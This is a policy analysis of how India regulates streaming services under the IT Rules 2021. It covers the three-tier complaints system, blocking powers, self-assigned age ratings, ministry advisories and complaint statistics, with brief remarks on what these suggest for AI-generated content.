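# India's self-regulation of streaming services and what it suggests for governing AI-generated content

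## The rules India wrote for streaming in 2021

India regulates streaming services such as Netflix and ZEE5 through a three-level complaints system. A viewer who objects to a film or series complains first to the service. A dissatisfied viewer can appeal to a council that the industry sets up, and then to a committee of government officials, which can recommend that the government block the title. The services choose the age ratings for their own titles, and no public body has to approve a title before release.

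The system dates from 25 February 2021, when the central government issued the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, or IT Rules 2021. The government made them under the Information Technology Act 2000 (the IT Act), India's main law on electronic records and cybercrime, so they took effect without a vote in Parliament. Part II of the Rules covers intermediaries, which are companies that store or pass on other people's content. Part III covers publishers, which are online news outlets and streaming services.

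The government has amended the Rules four times, in October 2022, April 2023, October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026). None of these amendments changed the three levels. The February 2026 amendment placed new duties on intermediaries to deal with deepfakes and other AI-generated material, which Indian law now calls "synthetically generated information". The Rules therefore contain one model for streaming, with which India has five years of experience, and another for AI-generated content.

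### Before 2021

A film needs a certificate from the Central Board of Film Certification (CBFC) before an Indian cinema may show it, and television channels must follow a Programme Code under a 1995 law on cable networks. Neither requirement applied to films and series streamed over the internet. Criminal law on obscenity and similar offences did apply, but nobody checked titles in advance.

The industry tried to fill the gap itself, but companies disagreed over how. In January 2019 its trade body, the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), published a voluntary code under which each service would handle its own complaints. Netflix and Hotstar signed it, but Amazon did not. A second code, in February 2020, added a common complaints council above the companies. A few services, including Hotstar, accepted it, but Netflix and Amazon did not. In September 2020 fifteen services, including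 Netflix and Amazon, agreed on a third code, which replaced the common council with an advisory panel at each company, made up of two of its executives and an outside adviser.

The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (MIB) declined to support this last version, objecting that it had no independent monitoring and that companies would be judging themselves. The 2021 rules legally required the kind of council that most large services had avoided in February 2020.

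Until November 2020, it was unclear which ministry was responsible for streaming. According to the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) oversaw the internet and the IT Act, while the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (MIB) oversaw print, radio and television. MIB had already gone beyond that remit in 2018, when it set up a committee to frame rules for online news. The government then assigned online films, series and news to MIB. But MIB had no streaming law to administer, so the 2021 Rules gave it part of MeitY's law.

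### Publishers and intermediaries

Almost everything in the Rules depends on whether a company is a publisher or an intermediary, and the test is who selects the content. A "publisher of online curated content", the legal name for a streaming service, plays a significant role in choosing its catalogue and owns, licenses or contracts for the titles. Netflix is a publisher because it buys the rights to a film and decides to offer it, while YouTube is an intermediary for a film that a user uploaded. Individuals who upload videos outside any systematic business or professional activity are not publishers.

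Under Section 79 of the IT Act, an intermediary is not liable for what its users post if it meets certain duties of care, a protection known as safe harbour. *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021*, a review by the independent group PRS Legislative Research, explains that intermediaries are protected because many are mere conduits and do not know what passes through them. An intermediary that neglects its duties loses the protection and may face prosecution, the junior information minister L. Murugan told Parliament in August 2026, as reported in Prokerala's *Govt to ensure internet remain free from obscene content, deepfakes* (2026). A streaming service does not have this protection for its catalogue because it chose the titles.

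| | Streaming service (publisher) | Social media platform (intermediary) |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Titles that the service selects | Posts that users upload |
| Governing rules | Part III | Part II |
| Ministry | MIB | MeitY |
| Liability | Answers for its titles under the general law | Safe harbour, while it meets its duties of care |
| Staff | A grievance officer based in India | A grievance officer; the largest platforms also need a chief compliance officer and a round-the-clock contact for the police, and all three must live in India |
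| Appeal from the company's decision | An industry council, then a committee of officials | Since 2023, an appeal committee that the government appoints |

People often get the staffing requirements wrong. The rules require only large social media platforms, not streaming services, to appoint a compliance officer and a police contact.

The line between intermediaries and publishers was already blurred when the government drew it. In its press release announcing the Rules, *Government notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules* (2021), the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting wrote that social media companies are "no longer limited to playing the role of pure intermediary" and often become publishers. The government has since questioned whether Meta counts as an intermediary for the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to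 Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026). It is also weighing a change to safe harbour that could make platforms liable for content that their algorithms promote, as Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reported in November.

### The three levels

A complaint against a streaming service must concern the Code of Ethics appended to the Rules. The Code contains few outright bans. A service must not show anything that a law or a court has prohibited. It must use "due caution and discretion" with content that affects India's sovereignty, security, foreign relations or public order, and it must consider the country's many races and religions when it portrays the beliefs of any group. The remaining, more concrete duties are age ratings in five categories, parental locks, age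 checks for adult titles, and better access for disabled viewers. A complainant can show fairly easily that a rating is wrong or a lock is missing, but it is much harder to establish from the finished film whether the producer was cautious enough.

**Level I is the service.** Anyone may complain, subscriber or not. The service must acknowledge the complaint within 24 hours, and its grievance officer must decide it within fifteen days. If the officer misses that deadline, the complaint moves up to Level II. A complainant who is unhappy with the decision has fifteen days to appeal.

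**Level II is a self-regulating body** set up by publishers or their associations. Its chair is a retired Supreme Court or High Court judge, or an independent eminent person from a field such as media, child rights or human rights. It can have up to six other members, who are experts from those fields. The body must register with MIB, which checks that its membership fits the Rules but does not choose the members. Most of the large services belong to IAMAI's Digital Publisher Content Grievances Council (DPCGC), which registered in August 2021. Every service must join such a body, but the Rules set no penalty for not joining.

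The body has fifteen days to decide. Under Rule 12 it may:

- warn, censure, admonish or reprimand the service
- require an apology
- require a warning card or disclaimer
- direct the service to change a title's age rating, its content description or its access controls
- direct the service to edit the title's synopsis
- refer the title to the ministry, if it thinks that deletion or changes are necessary on grounds of public order or national security.

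A Level II body's power to edit covers the synopsis but not the film. It cannot order a cut, remove a title or impose a fine. If a service ignores its instructions, the body's only recourse is to refer the matter to Level III within fifteen days of the missed deadline.

**Level III** is the government's oversight mechanism, run by MIB. A complainant who disagrees with the Level II decision has fifteen days to appeal. If every stage took the full time allowed, a complaint would reach Level III about sixty days after it was first made.

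Rule 14 provides for an Inter-Departmental Committee to hear these appeals. Its members come from MIB and from the ministries for women and children, law, home affairs, electronics, external affairs and defence. The "Authorised Officer", an MIB official of at least joint secretary rank, chairs it. MIB must make reasonable efforts to identify the service and give it notice to appear and reply. The Committee can then recommend any measure available to a Level II body, from a warning to a new age rating. It can also recommend two stronger measures: deleting or altering content to prevent incitement to a serious offence against public order, and blocking under Section 69A of the IT Act. MIB issues the order, with the approval of its Secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant. The Rules set no deadline for the Committee, and they provide for no fine at this level either.

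Under Rules 13 and 14, MIB may also refer a matter to the Committee on its own initiative, without a viewer's complaint, so a title can reach Level III without passing through the first two levels. This matters for services that belong to no council, and it lets the ministry bypass the industry's part in the process. In March 2026 the government proposed widening this route with a draft that would let the Committee hear any "matter" the ministry refers, not only complaints.

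Services and self-regulating bodies must publish the complaints they receive and what they did about them, and must update the figures every month.

### Section 69A and the power to block

Section 69A is older than the streaming rules; Parliament added it to the IT Act in 2008. It lets the central government order the blocking of online content, with written reasons, when it finds this "necessary or expedient" on one of the listed grounds. The grounds, as set out in UNODC's *Database of Legislation*, a United Nations collection of national laws, are:

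- the sovereignty and integrity of India
- the defence of India
- the security of the State
- friendly relations with foreign States
- public order
- preventing incitement to certain offences connected with any of these.

Section 69A does not list obscenity as a ground for blocking, so it gives the government no power to block a series for being indecent. India's Constitution does permit restrictions on speech for decency and morality, and the IT Act separately makes it a crime to publish obscene material. Most public anger about streaming has concerned sex and religion, so the government's strongest power over content is poorly suited to the most common complaints.

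Section 69A also allows the government to direct only its own agencies or intermediaries. A streaming service offering its own catalogue is neither, though the government can still block a title by ordering internet providers, which are intermediaries, to cut off access to it. Rules 15 and 16 go further and allow orders directly to publishers. The heaviest penalty connected with this system, up to seven years in prison and a fine, applies to intermediaries that disobey a Section 69A order, and the section sets no equivalent penalty for publishers.

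Rule 15 sets out the ordinary procedure. After the Committee has heard the case and recommended deletion or blocking, the Authorised Officer submits the recommendation to the Secretary of MIB. If the Secretary approves, the officer directs the publisher, a government agency or an intermediary to delete, alter or block the content by a stated time. The order may cover only a specific item or a list of items and may not require any company to stop operating.

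In emergencies, Rule 16 reverses the usual sequence and allows a block before the review. The Authorised Officer examines the content and sends the Secretary a written recommendation. The Secretary may then record the reasons and order an interim block without giving the publisher or intermediary "an opportunity of hearing", according to the text on Indian Kanoon, a free database of Indian law. Within 48 hours, the Authorised Officer must bring the case before the Committee. The Committee makes a recommendation, and the Secretary either confirms the block or lifts it. Rule 16 sets no deadline for the Committee's recommendation or the Secretary's decision, so an interim block can last longer than 48 hours.

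In January 2023 MIB used Rule 16 to make YouTube and Twitter remove links to a BBC documentary about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Both companies are intermediaries. Rule 8 extends Rules 15 and 16 to intermediaries, but the rest of Part III does not apply to them.

In 2023 SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, criticised the emergency procedure in *The Emergency Paradox*, partly because only members of the executive sit on the Committee. Rule 14 lets MIB add outside experts but does not require it to. The sequence of decisions supports the criticism more strongly than the membership does, because the official who recommends an emergency block also chairs the committee that reviews it, and the Secretary who imposed the block makes the final decision. PRS Legislative Research pointed out that the publisher has no right to be heard at any stage of an emergency case, including the review,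 whereas in an ordinary case it may appear and reply. As a further check, a review committee under the Cabinet Secretary, India's highest-ranking civil servant, must meet at least every two months and can set aside a block that falls outside Section 69A, but all its members are also officials.

MeitY runs an older blocking procedure under the same section, based on rules from 2009, and the two are easy to confuse. Under MeitY's procedure, a company gets 48 hours to submit its views before a committee meets. That committee met 39 times in 2021 and 53 times in 2022, according to an official reply on RTI Online, the government's portal for freedom-of-information requests. Over the two years it recommended blocking 6,268 Twitter addresses, or about 68 per meeting. The reply cited a rule that requests and complaints be kept strictly confidential.

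Section 79 gives the government a second route to removal besides Section 69A, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). Officials notify an intermediary that a post is unlawful, and an intermediary that leaves the post up risks losing its safe harbour. The grounds are wider than under Section 69A, since any breach of law may qualify. In December 2026 MeitY advised platforms to tell users when they remove a post after such a notice, but the advice does not cover Section 69A orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026).

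### The government's reasons and the first objections

The government presented Part III as the mildest workable option. In its press release, it called the design a "soft-touch self-regulatory architecture" and stressed that watching something at home over the internet differs from watching it in a cinema or on television, which is a reason for ratings and parental locks instead of certification. Parents and civil society groups had sent in complaints, courts had urged action, and officials had looked at how Singapore, Australia, the European Union and Britain handled the problem. Consulate General of India, Birmingham's *Information Technology (intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code), Rules, 2021*, a background note for the public, adds that people who objected to something on a streaming service did not know where to complain. This was a fair point, since the industry had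 gone through three voluntary codes in under two years, and some services had signed one and not another.

The public had no draft of the streaming rules (Part III) to comment on, so the consultation was thinner than the press release suggests. The draft rules that MeitY published in December 2018, which drew 171 comments, concerned intermediaries. For streaming, the release mentions only meetings that MIB held in Delhi, Mumbai and Chennai, where it urged the services to regulate themselves.

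Within months, critics attacked the Rules from opposite sides. On 5 March 2021 the Supreme Court heard a plea from Aparna Purohit, an Amazon Prime Video executive who faced arrest over *Tandav*, a political drama that complainants said insulted Hindu gods. The judges protected her from arrest and found the new Rules to be little more than guidelines, with "no effective mechanism" for screening content or acting against violators, as Deccan Herald's *Centre's regulations don't have provisions to take action against digital platforms* reported. They noted that the Rules did not provide for fines or prosecution, and Justice Ashok Bhushan said effective control would require legislation, according to The Wire's *OTT rules lack teeth*. The Rules also left publishers open to cases like Purohit's, because under Rule 9 they remain answerable under every other law, and a complaint to a grievance officer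 does not stop anyone from going to the police.

Free-speech groups thought the Rules too strong. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups and academics, objected that the government had created new categories of publisher and subjected them to an entirely new code. In September 2021, PRS doubted that the IT Act was meant to regulate publishers at all, and a ministry's rules cannot go beyond the Act they are made under. The Act gives legal recognition to electronic transactions and punishes cybercrime, while Parliament had passed a separate law for each of print, television and film. PRS also contrasted online news, which the Rules put under a ministry, with printed news, which is overseen by the independent Press Council of India.

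A statute could have addressed both complaints by giving the system penalties and a clear legal basis. Challenges to the Rules were pending in several High Courts when PRS published its review.

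## Age ratings that services give their own titles

A streaming service gives each of its titles one of five ratings, writes a short description of any content that may trouble viewers, and shows both before the title starts.

| Rating | Suitable for | What the service must provide |
|---|---|---|
| U | Everyone | Rating and description |
| U/A 7+ | Age 7 and over; younger children with parental guidance | Rating and description |
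| U/A 13+ | Age 13 and over; younger children with parental guidance | A parental lock as well |
| U/A 16+ | Age 16 and over; younger children with parental guidance | A parental lock as well |
| A | Adults only | A parental lock and a reliable age check |

The three U/A ratings are advice to parents, and only an A rating excludes any viewers. A service breaks no rule if a nine-year-old watches a U/A 16+ film with a parent's permission. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting based the five ratings on international practice and wanted them to help parents decide what their children watch, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022). India later replaced the single U/A rating for cinema films, which had a line at age 12, with the same 7+, 13+ and 16+ steps, the Kerala newspaper Metro Vaartha reported.

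The short description, called a content descriptor, lists things such as drug use, nudity, bad language, violence, horror and behaviour that children might copy. Where needed, the service must also advise viewer discretion at the start of the programme.

### How a service chooses a rating

The Code of Ethics lists seven criteria for classifying titles: themes and messages, violence, nudity, sex, language, drug and substance abuse, and horror. A service "may" use these criteria, according to the text on itlaw.in, a website on Indian technology law. A Schedule attached to the Code explains how to apply them, and MIB can modify it.

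The Schedule begins with four general factors that apply to every criterion. Under *context*, the rater may consider the story's period, the standards of the country it depicts, the manner of presentation, the apparent intention, the date of production and any special merit of the work. Under *theme*, how a work treats a subject matters more than the subject itself, although the most difficult themes, such as drug misuse or communal violence, are unlikely to suit ratings for younger viewers. The rater must also weigh the work's overall tone and impact, and its intended audience.

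The rest of the Schedule deals with particular issues, and only two of its entries point to definite ratings. Nudity in a sexual context is rated A, and sexual behaviour is rated from U/A 16+ to A, depending on how explicit it is. Drug misuse, dangerous acts that children might copy, and songs with sexual innuendo all call for a "higher" rating, but the Schedule sets no baseline. The degree and nature of violence matter, but there is no threshold. For language, the drafters accepted that nobody could list the acceptable words for each rating in every Indian language.

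Giving weight to context protects serious work, because a war film and a slasher film can show the same wound and deserve different ratings. But it also means that two services can rate similar titles differently and both follow the guidance. A wrong rating is therefore easy to prove only in clear cases, such as a U on a film with sexual nudity. A viewer who thinks a U/A 16+ title should have been rated A would find that much harder to prove.

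### A worked example

Suppose a service is about to release an eight-episode drama about a student in Mumbai who becomes addicted to heroin. One scene in the third episode shows the student injecting the drug. The characters swear heavily throughout. There is no nudity, and the only violence is a short fistfight.

The whole series is about drug addiction, so it can't be rated U or U/A 7+. If the injection had been a passing moment in a story about something else, the Schedule's guidance on drug misuse would have had less force, and the series might have qualified for U/A 13+.

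Raters have to consider whether children might copy behaviour they see on screen. When a series shows a student injecting a drug, the rating depends partly on how the director filmed the scene. A close view of each step in preparing the drug pushes the series towards an A (adults only) because a teenager could imitate it, whereas a shot of the student's face shows nothing to imitate.

The rater has to judge how much a title's swearing would offend its expected audience, given the language and region. Heavy swearing makes a U/A 13+ rating hard to defend, although nothing in the Schedule expressly rules out that rating.

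Context and overall impact can affect which of the remaining ratings the series gets. If it shows the student's decline honestly, the rater can treat that as a reason for the lower one. If it makes the drug scenes glamorous and the consequences minor, the same material points to an A.

A bleak series with a discreet injection scene would most likely be rated U/A 16+, with a descriptor such as "drug use, strong language". A stricter rater could choose A and still be following the Schedule. An A rating would require an age check, whereas U/A 16+ requires only a parental lock. The service must also decide whether the third episode should set the rating for the other seven.

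### What is known about ratings in practice

Very little is publicly known about how services rate their titles. The Rules do not specify who at a company should rate titles, what training that person needs, or whether a colleague should check the result. In March 2025 nine members of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, asked whether services had to disclose how they classify titles internally, and whether stricter penalties were coming. The minister's reply, in the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Disclosure of Content Moderation and Age-Classification Processes by OTT Platforms* (2025), listed the five ratings but mentioned no duty to disclose or new penalties. Services must publish monthly reports on complaints, but these do not show how they arrived at their ratings.

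No independent study appears to have compared different services' ratings of the same title, or a service's ratings with the CBFC's. Comparing a service's ratings with the CBFC's would now be fairly simple for films that played in cinemas first, because both systems use the same age categories.

The main evidence that self-rating works comes from the industry. Shreya, Rizvi and colleagues (2023), in *IT Rules, 2021*, interviewed 33 people about the streaming rules and the creative industry, including services, lawyers, academics and film-makers. Most services said they already had most of the required ratings before the Rules and that the change caused no major disruption. Services also thought the self-rating process was working well. These are companies' accounts of their own performance. IAMAI published the study jointly with the think tank The Dialogue, and the director of IAMAI's complaints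 council was one of its editors. The study is good evidence that the rating duty is easy to meet, but the researchers did not check any titles, so it does not show whether the ratings are right.

Since September 2023, separate rules have required streaming services to show health warnings with scenes of tobacco use. *Tobacco imagery in movies and web series streaming in India* (2024), an independent study, examined 29 films and 31 series on seven popular services and found that tobacco was common and that the titles did not comply with the rules. The rules were only about six months old when the study came out, and a missing warning is a different failing from a wrong rating. Still, the services had a legal duty to show the warnings, and doing so requires almost no judgement. Their failure to comply is a reason to want an outside check on age ratings, which require a good deal of judgement.

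### Parental locks and age checks

The Code requires a "reliable" age verification mechanism for titles rated A, but does not define "reliable". MIB's FAQ booklet repeats the requirement without describing a method. A service could ask for a date of birth, require a PIN, rely on a payment card or demand an identity document. A child can easily enter a false date of birth. Checking an identity document would be much more reliable, but would give the company a record of which named people watched which A-rated titles. Lawyers and policy experts told Shreya and colleagues that services needed to apply age checks carefully because of these privacy concerns.

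Even a strict check may establish only that the account holder is an adult. *Violent films on OTT* (2025), an opinion piece in The Week, made this point about *Marco*, a very violent Malayalam film. Its television broadcast was blocked because it did not get the softer certificate it needed, but it was available on streaming services, where a child could watch it through an existing household account.

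An undated article in the business magazine Entrepreneur reported that Netflix offered children's profiles but required no extra step to watch an adult title. Netflix may have changed its controls since. According to the article, each additional step annoys adults who are entitled to watch, and services had not found a way to satisfy the Rules without putting viewers off.

In a shared household, keeping children away from unsuitable titles depends mostly on the parental lock. The Code requires services to offer locks for titles rated U/A 13+ or higher, but a lock has no effect until a parent sets it. It is unclear how many Indian parents do this, as neither the ministry's replies to Parliament nor the industry study gives a figure. Civil society experts told Shreya and colleagues that children and especially parents needed more help to understand the system, which suggests the experts doubted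 that families were making full use of it.

### The ministry's advisories

MIB has written to the services to remind them of their duties, but it has not publicly audited their ratings. At least three of these letters since November 2024 have dealt with ratings or warnings, one about obscene content and two about drug scenes.

On 19 February 2025, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting sent its *Advisory on adherence of Indian Laws and the Code of Ethics* (2025) to streaming services and their self-regulating bodies. The ministry wrote that members of Parliament, statutory organisations and the public had complained about obscene, pornographic and vulgar content on streaming services and social media. It advised services to follow the law and the Code, including "stricter adherence" to age classification, and asked the self-regulating bodies to take "proactive action" against violations.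 It also listed four laws under which publishing obscene or pornographic material is an offence.

The advisory did not identify any misrated title or set a new standard for choosing ratings. It also treated illegal content and wrong ratings as one problem, although an obscene film is illegal even with an A rating and a misrated film may contain nothing illegal. Stricter classification can keep children away from adult material, but it cannot resolve a complaint that a title should not be on the service.

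On 26 November 2024, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (MIB) advised services by letter to take care with drug scenes, classify them properly, add warnings and consider public health messages. Its *Display of Warning relating to the Harmful Effects of Drug Abuse*, issued on 24 August 2026, is much more specific. Services should show this text during scenes of drug use: "Illicit Narcotics Destroy Health and Guarantees Imprisonment. Say No to Drugs". The text must be legible and stay up long enough to read. The advisory covers only titles released on or after 24 August 2026.

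MIB did not ask services to cut drug scenes, and it let them choose the duration, screen position and format of the anti-drug message, as exchange4media's *After 2024 advisory, MIB reiterates anti-drug messaging push on OTT platforms* (2026) pointed out. Four days earlier, the ministry had asked private television channels to carry the same message during their programmes, whether or not a scene showed drugs.

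In the heroin series, the new warning would appear over the injection scene in the third episode, and the age rating would stay the same. The rating and descriptor help viewers decide whether to watch, while the drug warning gives them a government message as they watch. Some directors will reasonably see that as an intrusion, particularly in a series that already shows what heroin does to its main character.

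### Do the advisories bind?

MIB's wording suggests that its advisories do not have the force of orders. The ministry "advised" services to show the drug warning and "requested" them to comply, and it named no penalty. Rule 13 also separates the ministry's power to issue guidance and advisories from its power to issue orders and directions. The power to issue orders and directions would be largely redundant if advisories had the same force.

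Parts of an advisory may repeat duties that exist elsewhere. Mondaq's legal note *MIB issues latest advisory for OTT platforms amid content regulation debate* described the February 2025 letter as requiring services to classify their titles by age, but that duty came from the Code. Even the Code's force was in doubt, since the Bombay and Madras High Courts had stayed the rule that obliges publishers to follow it. The text of the drug warning, however, appears nowhere in the Code. The Schedule treats drugs as a reason for a higher rating, and a drama does not break the narcotics law merely by showing someone using heroin.

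A service that ignored the advisory would still be taking a risk, because the ministry can take the matter straight to the Inter-Departmental Committee, which can recommend a warning card. The service could reply that it had not breached the Code, but it would have to argue this to officials whose ministry wrote the advisory. Many companies would rather add a line of text. The trade press seems to see the message as required in practice, since exchange4media called it mandatory in places, though it also quoted the letter's softer language.

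In September 2026 MIB replaced the 1991 guidelines for certifying cinema films with new ones that make the same anti-drug warning compulsory, Jha (2026) reported in *Now, Films Must Carry Anti-Drug Warnings*. The rule covers films that depict trafficking as well as drug use, according to Outlook India's *Centre mandates anti-drug warning in films under Cinematograph Act* (2026). The CBFC can check for the warning before a film reaches cinemas, but nobody checks streaming titles for it before release.

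### The case for rating by the maker

The industry's main argument is that subscribers choose each title and can read its rating first, whereas a television channel sends the same programme to every household at a fixed time. The government once accepted this reasoning. When a petitioner asked the Delhi High Court in 2018 to order guidelines for streaming, the government replied that on-demand services did not need the same scrutiny as television or cinema, and the court dismissed the case, according to Shreya and colleagues.

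The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (MIB) has also defended self-rating on grounds of artistic freedom, because film-makers do not need the CBFC's permission to release their work online. When Rajya Sabha member Saket Gokhale asked in December 2023 whether the government planned a censorship or certification system for streaming, the minister pointed to "self certification" in MIB's *Regulation of Content on OTT Platforms* (2023). The ministry's position became less certain in July 2026, when it began considering compulsory CBFC certificates for films on streaming services, according to The New Indian Express' *After 'Satluj' takedown, Centre considers CBFC certification for OTT films* (2026).

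Self-rating is also practical, because the service has the complete work before anyone else outside the production and can rate every episode of a long series without waiting in a queue. Shreya and colleagues found that two-thirds of the services they interviewed had implemented the streaming rules without significant harm to their business.

A company that rates its own titles has an interest in rating them leniently, but film producers have a similar interest under the CBFC. Producers of violent films often seek a U/A certificate, or have an A changed to a U/A after the cinema run, so that they can sell the television rights, according to The Week. A streaming service has less to lose from an A rating, because every adult subscriber can still watch the title. If it is tempted to rate a title too low, the reason is more likely to be the inconvenience of the age check. The more serious weakness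 of self-rating is that errors are found only when someone complains, and a parent who trusted a wrong rating may never learn that it was wrong.

Age ratings depend on three features of films and series, no matter who assigns them. The work has to be finished, because the rater judges its overall impact. Someone who had seen only half of the heroin drama could not know whether it would end as a warning or a celebration. The work also needs a known maker, or at least a known company behind the release, who can answer a complaint and carry out an order to change the rating. Finally, the rating has to exist before release, because it is meant to help people decide whether to watch. A live broadcast has no finished version to rate, and a chatbot's reply does not exist until a user asks for it.

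## Complaints to the services and to their industry council

The system relies on viewers to report wrong age ratings and other breaches of the Code of Ethics. Together, the large services receive hundreds of complaints a month, but few concern the Code. Very few viewers then appeal to an industry council. The main one, IAMAI's DPCGC, received fifteen complaints in its first two years.

### One complaint from start to finish

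In June 2021 Hotstar released a trailer for *Grahan*, an eight-part series about the anti-Sikh riots of 1984. Some viewers thought the trailer gave a false account of the riots, and on 18 June they complained to the service. Hotstar replied within three days, and the viewers then appealed to the Digital Media Content Regulatory Council (DMCRC), a second Level II body that broadcasters had set up for their own streaming services. By 10 July the council had watched the trailer and dismissed the appeal, according to Lal's *First meeting of OTT self-regulatory body* (2021).

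The council found nothing in the trailer to suggest that a Sikh man had taken part in looting or arson, and noted that the trailer described the series as fiction inspired by a Hindi novel. The members unanimously thought it unreasonable to judge several hours of drama by a trailer of 2 minutes and 24 seconds. That is a good reason not to condemn the series, but it is a weaker answer to a complaint about the trailer, because many people see the trailer without watching the series.

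The case took about three weeks, well within the time limits. However, one of the council's seven members, Mihir Rale, represented Hotstar, and Lal did not report whether Rale took part in the decision.

### What the services publish

Each service must make a "true and full" monthly disclosure that includes its reply to every complainant, according to itlaw.in's *Chapter VI*. In practice, services publish only a table of numbers. The table separates complaints under the Code of Ethics from all others and gives the number of Code complaints the service agreed with. Readers cannot tell which titles people complained about or how the service replied.

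MediaNama, an Indian technology policy news site, compared six services' reports for November 2023. The closed complaints in the table below include some left over from October.

| Service | Received | Closed | Closed complaints under the Code | Service agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Prime Video | 263 | 264 | 6 | 1 |
| JioCinema | 141 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SonyLIV | 57 | 57 | 1 | 0 |
| Netflix | 32 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
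| Amazon miniTV | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Disney+ Hotstar | 1 | 1 | Not reported | Not reported |

The six services received 500 complaints. At least fourteen of the 366 they closed (about 4%) concerned the Code, and the services agreed with two of those. The rest were probably about matters like billing and playback, though the reports do not list their subjects. Amazon received similar numbers of complaints in October (261) and December (283), according to MediaNama's *grievance redressal* page. Apple's *Monthly Grievance Disclosure* (2024) for March 2024 listed 74 complaints, none under the Code.

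JioCinema still had 140 of its 141 complaints open at the end of November. It may not have missed any deadline, because the fifteen-day limit applies only to complaints under the Code, and its report did not show how many of the open complaints were under the Code.

ZEE5 had not updated its figures when MediaNama checked, and Viacom18, which owned the service Voot, did not disclose any. In 2022 Entrackr, a news site covering Indian start-ups, had found that some services did not publish reports, some had stopped, and others had left old ones on their websites.

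Chaupal's *Disclosure of Grievance Details by the Publisher* (2026), the regional service's report for May 2026, recorded no complaints. A small service may well go a month without one, but its viewers may also not have known they could complain. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

### Complaints sent to the ministry

Viewers can also write to MIB, directly or through the central government's complaints portal. Anurag Thakur, then the minister, told the Rajya Sabha that MIB had received 265 complaints about streaming since the Rules took effect and had dealt with them all. Inc42's report of his reply, *MIB Has Redressed All 265 Grievances Received Against OTT Content*, is undated, but Thakur left the ministry in June 2024, so the figure covers a little over three years at most.

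Thakur told reporters in March 2023 that complaints about abusive and obscene content were increasing and that the government might change the rules, according to The News Minute's *OTT platforms given freedom for creativity, not obscenity*. But MIB counted only 104 complaints about streaming in the year to March 2024. The following year it counted 1,086, according to the ministry's annual reports, cited in Fazal (2026), *OTT platforms see 944% jump in complaints to 1,086 in FY25*.

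Officials attributed the rise to more people using streaming services, growth in regional markets and greater sensitivity about themes and age ratings. Complaints to MIB about online news also rose, from 196 to 859, so part of the increase may reflect people becoming more willing to complain to the ministry about any subject.

MIB answers some of these complaints itself and sends the others to the companies. On 7 August 2026 the junior minister, L. Murugan, told the Rajya Sabha that the ministry forwards complaints to the streaming services concerned, which resolve them under the Rules, according to Webindia123's *Violation of Code of Ethics addressed under three-tier grievance redressal mechanism*. A complaint sent to the government instead of the service may therefore still be handled at Level I.

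Forwarding complaints to the service gives the company a chance to correct its own mistake, and officials avoid ruling on every film that offends someone. But it makes the statistics harder to use, because the same complaint may appear in both the ministry's count and the service's.

Murugan did not say how many complaints MIB had forwarded or how they ended. In April 2025 a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, had asked for the number of complaints by state. MIB's reply, *Violation of Religion Sentiments on OTT Platforms* (2025), gave no number. It came two days after the end of the financial year in which MIB counted 1,086 complaints.

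### Who sits on the councils

The DPCGC consists of a council of member companies and a separate Grievance Redressal Board, which has a chair and six other members and hears appeals, according to Business Insider India. The board is also responsible for checking that members follow the Code, so it can examine a service's ratings without waiting for an appeal.

Fourteen services belonged to the DPCGC when it registered on 18 August 2021. They included Netflix, Amazon Prime Video, Apple and MX Player, along with smaller services such as Hoichoi and Ullu. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Registration of Digital Publisher Content Grievances Council (DPCGC) as Self Regulatory Body* (2021) lists the first board:

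- Arjan Kumar Sikri, a retired Supreme Court judge, as chair
- an actress
- a film producer
- a senior advocate
- the director of the Centre for Social Research, as a civil society representative
- a lawyer employed by Amazon
- a lawyer employed by Netflix.

Two of the seven members therefore worked for companies whose decisions the board reviews. They could not outvote the others, and their knowledge of how services classify titles may have been useful. But it is unclear whether they must withdraw when a case concerns their own employer.

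IAMAI describes the DPCGC as independent in *Digital Publisher Content Grievances Council*, its page about the body. It does not say there who funds the council, and the contact person has an IAMAI email address. Because IAMAI is the companies' trade association, the money probably comes from the industry, directly or indirectly, as it does for most self-regulating bodies. The case for the council's independence rests mainly on its chair and the four other members who do not work for a streaming service.

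The DMCRC has closer ties to the industry. The Indian Broadcasting and Digital Foundation, the broadcasters' association, set it up in 2021, after some broadcasters had reportedly become unhappy with how IAMAI was handling relations with the government. The DMCRC heard the *Grahan* appeal that summer, but the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (MIB) did not register it until May 2023. MIB's *Registration of Digital Media Content Regulatory Council (DMCRC)* (2023) lists nine member services, including Disney+ Hotstar, SonyLIV, ZEE5 and Sun NXT. Its chair, Vikramajit Sen, is also a retired Supreme Court judge. The other six members were three film-makers, a television producer and one representative each from SonyLIV and Hotstar. None came from child rights or human rights, two of the fields the Rules name.

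With two councils, a viewer has to work out which one covers a particular service. This was a serious obstacle for SonyLIV's viewers in 2022. According to Entrackr, SonyLIV reported 246 complaints that August and rejected them all, and the DMCRC's website was inactive when Entrackr checked. Some viewers did appeal, since Hotstar reported that both complaints it received that June had been escalated. Entrackr asked the DMCRC's chair for details of its decisions and tried to reach the broadcasters' association, but reported no results. The *Grahan* case is still one of the few DMCRC decisions whose reasoning is public.

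### What the DPCGC has decided

Entrackr found that the DPCGC dealt with twelve appeals from September 2021 to July 2022 and dismissed all of them. The council published monthly statistics but no details of individual cases. Storyboard18, a news site on advertising and media, reported that the council had received fifteen complaints by July 2023, of which two were pending. If both counts are complete, only about three new complaints reached the council in the second year. No later total appears to have reached the press or Parliament, although the council has a duty to publish monthly figures.

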